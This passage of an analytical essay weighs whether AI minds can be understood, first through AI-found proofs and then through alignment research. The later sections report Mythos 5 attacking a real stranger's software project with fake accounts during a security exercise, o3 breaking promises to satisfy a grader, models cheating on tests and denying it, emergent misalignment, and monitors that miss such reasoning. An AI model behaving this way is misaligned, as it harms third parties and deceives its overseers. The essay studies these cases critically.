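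Mathematicians often improve greatly on the first proof of a result. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The argument had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages. In a lecture in the summer of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that his profession should put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

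Machines have so far been poor at this second task. The mathematician Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, complains that current models solve problems much better than they communicate the solutions. Their arguments are often cryptic and full of needless calculation, even when they contain important new ideas. Humans can also fail to communicate their discoveries. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which he assumes for the sake of argument is valid. Mochizuki released it in 2012, and the mathematical community still does not fully understand it. Mochizuki has an ordinary human brain, so failing to follow an argument does not show that its author has a different kind of mind. The author may have explained it badly or made a mistake.

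Two weeks is also very little time to understand a major proof. Grigori Perelman posted his roughly seventy-page proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003, and other experts took until 2006 to publish full accounts of it. By that standard, it would be surprising if anyone already understood the Riemann proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theater in Cambridge on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about it, so experts had at least begun to study it. For now, the proof doesn't support either Vinge or his critics.

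People understood another 2026 result from the beginning. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which connects every point in a network using links with the lowest total weight. Computer scientists had sought a method this fast for decades. The three wrote that an OpenAI model had produced all the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. This is what universality predicts, but one case doesn't show that experts will always be able to understand such results.

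### Who will do the understanding

When OpenAI released a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 26, it treated explaining the proof as a separate job from finding it. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The company's models had found the proof eight days earlier, and it was in Lean a day after that. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called this and two other new results "raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organize groups to work out what the results meant. That work was only starting, although finding the proof and checking it by computer had taken days.

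The most prominent protest against this way of doing mathematics came in September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were getting little out of the solution. Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. They explained that mathematicians normally discuss and simplify a new idea over years, until a student can learn it from a textbook. They feared that rushed solutions would leave no time for this, and that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without people willing to look after them.

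The medalists worried about whether anyone would do the work of understanding what machines had found. Unlike Vinge, they did not say that people were incapable of it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it does for some human proofs. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, was more critical of the medalists, arguing that mathematicians had not put understanding first either. Cohn concedes part of this, acknowledging that his colleagues give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. If experts are slow to digest the new proofs, poor incentives may be part of the reason.

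Papers have also become weaker evidence that their authors understand them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee introduced the requirement because, it said, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video is a modest test, since an author could read out an explanation written by a machine, but it at least requires an author to try to explain the work.

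The amount of work needed to understand AI results may matter more than its difficulty. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each of OpenAI's 372 October results very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If a team of five people needed a year to digest each one, the whole set would take 1,860 person-years, and the machines could produce many more in the meantime. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave both understanding and application to AI. Even if universality is true, people could therefore lack the time to understand most of the world they live in.

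### Reading a model's internal activity

A posthuman mind may be harder to understand than the results it produces. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what happens inside AI systems. They have a great advantage over neuroscientists, since they can record every number in a network and change any of them to see the effect.

Even so, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce. His team at Anthropic was moving away from that goal toward safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in systems that monitor its models, although the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

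The first finding gives Vinge's claim little support, because people also have trouble explaining much simpler minds. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986 but still cannot fully explain the worm's behavior. A system can be hard to explain fully because its many parts affect one another, even if it has no thoughts that people could not follow.

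Translating a model's internal activity into text supports Hanson's view that people could understand the general nature of other minds even if they missed the details. But a tool that always produces English will do so whether or not the activity has an English equivalent. Researchers can test a translation by altering the activity and checking whether the model's behavior changes as the translation implies. For example, if the translation describes a model planning to use "rabbit" as a rhyme, suppressing that activity should make the model choose another word. Such tests can show that what a translation includes is correct, but it is much harder to find out how much it omits.

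### What would count for Vinge

None of these machines is clearly superhuman in Vinge's strong sense. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but nothing it does is beyond human understanding. A system that finds proofs by trying far more approaches than a human could may be doing a human kind of thinking faster and on a larger scale, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. These cases are therefore little evidence against his claim about strongly superhuman minds.

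People also set the questions in these cases. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, people wrote the rules of chess, and people designed Lean so that each step of a proof would be simple enough to check. A machine that answers human questions in a human formal language gives almost no evidence about questions people could not ask. Language models also learn from human writing, which makes their ideas more likely to resemble human ones. AlphaZero is a better test in that respect because it did not learn from people, but chess is a very narrow domain.

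The evidence would favor Vinge if machines produced a useful result that no expert could grasp after years of good teaching. The result would have to work, so that nobody could dismiss it as a mistake. The machines would also have to have taught experts other difficult results successfully, because otherwise poor teaching might explain the failure. Finally, the result would need to have a pattern that experts could try to grasp, rather than consist of a trillion unrelated cases.

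Schut and colleagues' method suggests a way to test for this last condition. If a second machine studied a few hundred examples of a new idea and then used it to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, that would be good evidence that the idea was general rather than a long list of cases. If the best human experts still could not use the idea after studying the same examples for ten years, with patient machine tutors and unlimited notebooks, the most natural explanation would be that they lacked a capacity the machine had. The case would be stronger still if people with faster brain implants also failed, but those with implants that let them hold more ideas in mind at once succeeded.

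A defender of universality could reply that ten years was not enough. The claim sets no limit on how long understanding may take, so a failure to understand something within a fixed period cannot refute it. Such a failure would still matter to people deciding whether to create posthumans.

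## What trained AI systems show about shared values

People who hope that machines will carry human values forward need to know whether a machine has goals and what they are, even though experts can study its proofs without knowing this. Language models offer some evidence, because they learn from human writing and their makers then train them toward chosen aims. These models are the closest thing so far to the heirs that Moravec and Kurzweil expected to absorb human culture.

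An AI system could have human moral concepts without endorsing human values when asked, or endorse them without acting on them. In the same way, an accountant who steals from a charity knows what theft is and would probably say that stealing from the poor is wrong. Neither a test of his moral vocabulary nor an interview about his values would reveal anything unusual.

### Moral concepts

Predicting the next line of a novel requires some idea of what the characters would find cruel or generous, whether the speaker is the villain or the heroine. So it is not very surprising that models learned human moral concepts early. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral judgments of 464 scenarios with the average judgments of human participants and found a correlation of 0.95. Some of the scenarios may have been in the model's training data, which would make the match less impressive.

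In a harder comparison, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm, the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. In a second experiment, most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" if a nurse asked whether to report a colleague, and also if she asked whether to keep quiet.

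Nobody with a firm view about the colleague would answer that way. But the models clearly understood what the dilemmas were about, having learned the concepts from human writing. The later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot probably distorted how they applied those concepts, since the researchers compared models with and without that training and found that the biases were linked to it.

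### What models say they value

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that Anthropic's model Claude expressed in ordinary use. They took 700,000 anonymized conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which a good answer depended more on judgment than on facts. Claude labeled the values that each response stated or implied. For example, if a user complained that her job did not suit her and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

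The labels included 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Every value in two of psychologists' standard lists of human values seemed to have a counterpart among the labels. Claude usually supported the values that users expressed and often repeated them. It strongly resisted them in only 3.0% of conversations, mostly when a user seemed to be asking for something Anthropic's rules forbid.

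This is good evidence that the training did roughly what Anthropic wanted. It is weaker evidence of what Claude would do if acting on a value meant giving something up. Helpfulness and professionalism are values that a job calls for, and an employer can't tell much from a waiter's good manners about whether he would steal. Huang and colleagues are careful to define a value by what appears in the responses, without claiming that it is a property of the model itself.

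Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that a model's makers had not chosen. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then had 23 models choose between pairs of them, and reversed the order of each pair to check that the models were not just picking the first option. To see whether the choices fitted together, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and found the numbers that best predicted the choices. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

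P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is ahead of y by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. Their preferences were also rarely circular, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a vacation, and a vacation to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options produced a circular preference. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems of their own, some of them unwelcome. In some cases, models ranked their own existence above human well-being.

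That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. An actor who has studied the part of Scrooge could answer thousands of questions consistently as Scrooge without sharing his values. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for indifference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' answers to surveys about cultural values shifted with small changes in question format, and warned that a narrow set of tests could mislead researchers. Averaging over both orders of the options removes one such effect but not the rest. The forced-choice study does show that large models can rank a very wide range of outcomes consistently, but questions alone cannot establish whether those rankings guide what the models do.

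### An attack on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to insert harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

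During the attack, Mythos 5 described its target as a simulated character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the incident would be evidence about the model's knowledge but would show little about its values. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether it was a mistake by replaying the incident in a simulation that could not harm anyone. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, each implying or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model carry on, and separately questioned it about what it was doing.

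With about four statements added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet it kept attacking. Even with all 16 statements added, it continued in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and the attacks fell to three runs in 25. They rightly find it worrying that the number was not zero. It is at least as interesting that the instruction greatly changed what Mythos 5 did, while the information that a real person would be hurt made no measurable difference.

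The model's reasons for thinking that the target was simulated were also poor. When the researchers asked whether the target was a real person, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers commonly have such files in their projects. Sometimes it argued that the exercise must have a solution, that attacking this person was the only solution left, and that the person must therefore be part of the exercise. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and every one of them supported going ahead. If these had been honest mistakes, some would probably have supported stopping. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

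Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three models clearly attacked people they had called real. The researchers also relied on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out what drove the models' behavior.

People fail this kind of test too. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a short talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Only 10% of those told to hurry stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Some of the students were on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan. A gap between what an agent says and what it does is therefore not a sign of an alien mind. But walking past a stranger is a much smaller failing than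 setting out to harm one, and the students had not been told repeatedly that the man was really ill.

### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such attacks were, and ran each of eight models through them several times. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
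|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while OpenAI's attacked more with each release. Both trends are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its values in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect this, and they may have attacked less because of it. The researchers say they cannot tell how much of the improvement this explains.

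The models' reasons for not attacking are more informative than the totals. Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore reflect a lack of skill more than unwillingness, and a more capable model with the same motives might well attack.

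Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable check either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, describes separate tests in which AISI caught all five models cheating on security tasks, and most of them did not admit it when asked.

### Learning to please the grader

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The developers hope the model will acquire their goals, but it might acquire the goal of getting a high score instead. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, models with either goal behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart by watching their behavior.

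Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Their method had three steps:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, describing what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leaders want, and made the two conflict.
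2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the grader and the leaders had swapped preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The measure of how far it follows the grader is the difference between two rates:

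(promises broken when the grader rewards finishing) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty).

When o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, an early version broke its promise 24% of the time and a late version 9%. When it believed the opposite, the early version broke its promise 40% of the time and the late version 87%. The difference between the two conditions was therefore 16 percentage points for the early version and 78 for the late one. Someone who had tested the model only when it believed honesty was rewarded would have thought that training had improved its character.

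The researchers found a milder version of the same trend in trivial programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leaders. When the documents set users against the leaders, with no grader involved, its behavior changed comparatively little, which makes it harder to explain the result as a general increase in suggestibility.

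The results hold only for the tasks in the study, and companies do not release models without safety training. The method also does not show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, the study is directly relevant to Hanson's worry about value drift. He was thinking of changes over generations, but here one model's aims changed greatly within a single training run.

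### Small lessons with large effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect of training, which they named *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code whose author did not tell the user about its security flaws. Afterward, on a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humanity. A second model was trained on the same code, but with users who had asked for flawed examples to use in a class, and it showed no such change. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the code itself.

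The effect extends beyond GPT-4o and programming. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training a smaller model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers to other questions rose from zero to 40.7%. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions draw much worse answers than others. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could partly predict how badly it would answer afterward. The training may therefore bring out existing tendencies more than it creates new ones.

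Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for one explanation in 2025. The narrow training increased a pattern of internal activity that was strongest when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. On this account, the model has learned from human writing what sort of person quietly hands over dangerous code, and it starts to answer as that person would. Its bad values then come from people as much as its good ones do. Kurzweil hoped that machines would reflect the values of the society that produced them, and they may, but they can also learn from the many villains in that society's writing.

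### Training that improved behavior

The same malleability can work in people's favor. The OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to largely undo emergent misalignment. In the Llama experiment, the researchers added a pattern associated with honesty to the model's internal activity as it ran. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The model also did better than the original on a separate test of honesty but was still considerably more harmful, which suggests that good values do not always go together.

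Companies also try to train good values into their models from the start, and some publish the values they are aiming for. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and which explains the reasons for most of its guidance. Outsiders can then compare a model's conduct with its developer's intentions. Publication does not guarantee that the two match, since Mythos 5 came out about five months after the constitution.

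The evidence is better for a narrower set of written principles. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to reason about a short text prohibiting deception and covert actions, such as hiding relevant information. In tests across a wide range of situations that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%. A real change in values should carry over to new situations in this way. However, the trained model also commented more often that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it made such comments. Højmark and colleagues report that the training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

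Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its choices matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias decreased, even in scenarios that had not come up in the retraining. This result again concerns stated preferences, but it suggests that developers need not accept whatever preferences a model acquires.

Serious misconduct also seems to be rare so far. After Claude models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four break-ins the company already knew about and no others as severe. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This review could miss attacks if models can convince themselves that an attack is harmless, because the reviewing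 model may accept the same reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in an earlier incident for this reason.

### Motives that people can recognize

Together, these findings suggest that machines acquire human moral concepts easily but human motives much less reliably. A model needs the concepts to predict what people write, so it learns them even if no one tries to teach them. Its motives depend on what its training happens to reward, and graders can reward only what they can observe. Yudkowsky's plan is to have a machine work out what humanity would want on reflection. If this interpretation of the findings is right, getting a machine to understand that question is easier than he once expected, but getting it to care about the answer is as hard as ever.

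Models do not act on shared values reliably, but most behave decently most of the time, and Opus 5.5 did not attack anyone in 300 simulated runs. Models may also have the right motives but be bad at applying them to a long and difficult task. In many of the attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, the models never considered whether somebody might get hurt. A victim would see little difference between a model that does not care about harm and one that does not think to consider it. The distinction is still important for anyone trying to fix the problem, because the second kind of model may need only a habit of checking.

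The motives that did appear are easy to understand. Mythos 5 seems to have wanted to finish its task and to have believed whatever let it do so. The late version of o3 acted like a student who cares only about the exam. People can make sense of such systems, as Davidson and Brandom would expect. The systems' conduct does not support the idea that machine values must be incomprehensible to humans. It also shows that understanding a system offers little protection, since the stranger whose project Mythos 5 attacked would have been no safer had they understood its aims.

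### Machines that still need people

Like the systems behind the new mathematical results, these models are not strongly superhuman, and they learned from human writing. Their easily recognized motives are therefore weak evidence that the strongly superhuman minds Vinge described would have recognizable motives too.

Roden's posthumans are even more remote, because they would not depend on people as present models do. That dependence affects what tests can show as well as how dangerous a model is. If a model behaves well because it expects to be graded, its good behavior depends on having a grader, and a disconnected machine would have none under human control. Humans have supervised every test so far, so the tests cannot show directly what a model would do unsupervised.
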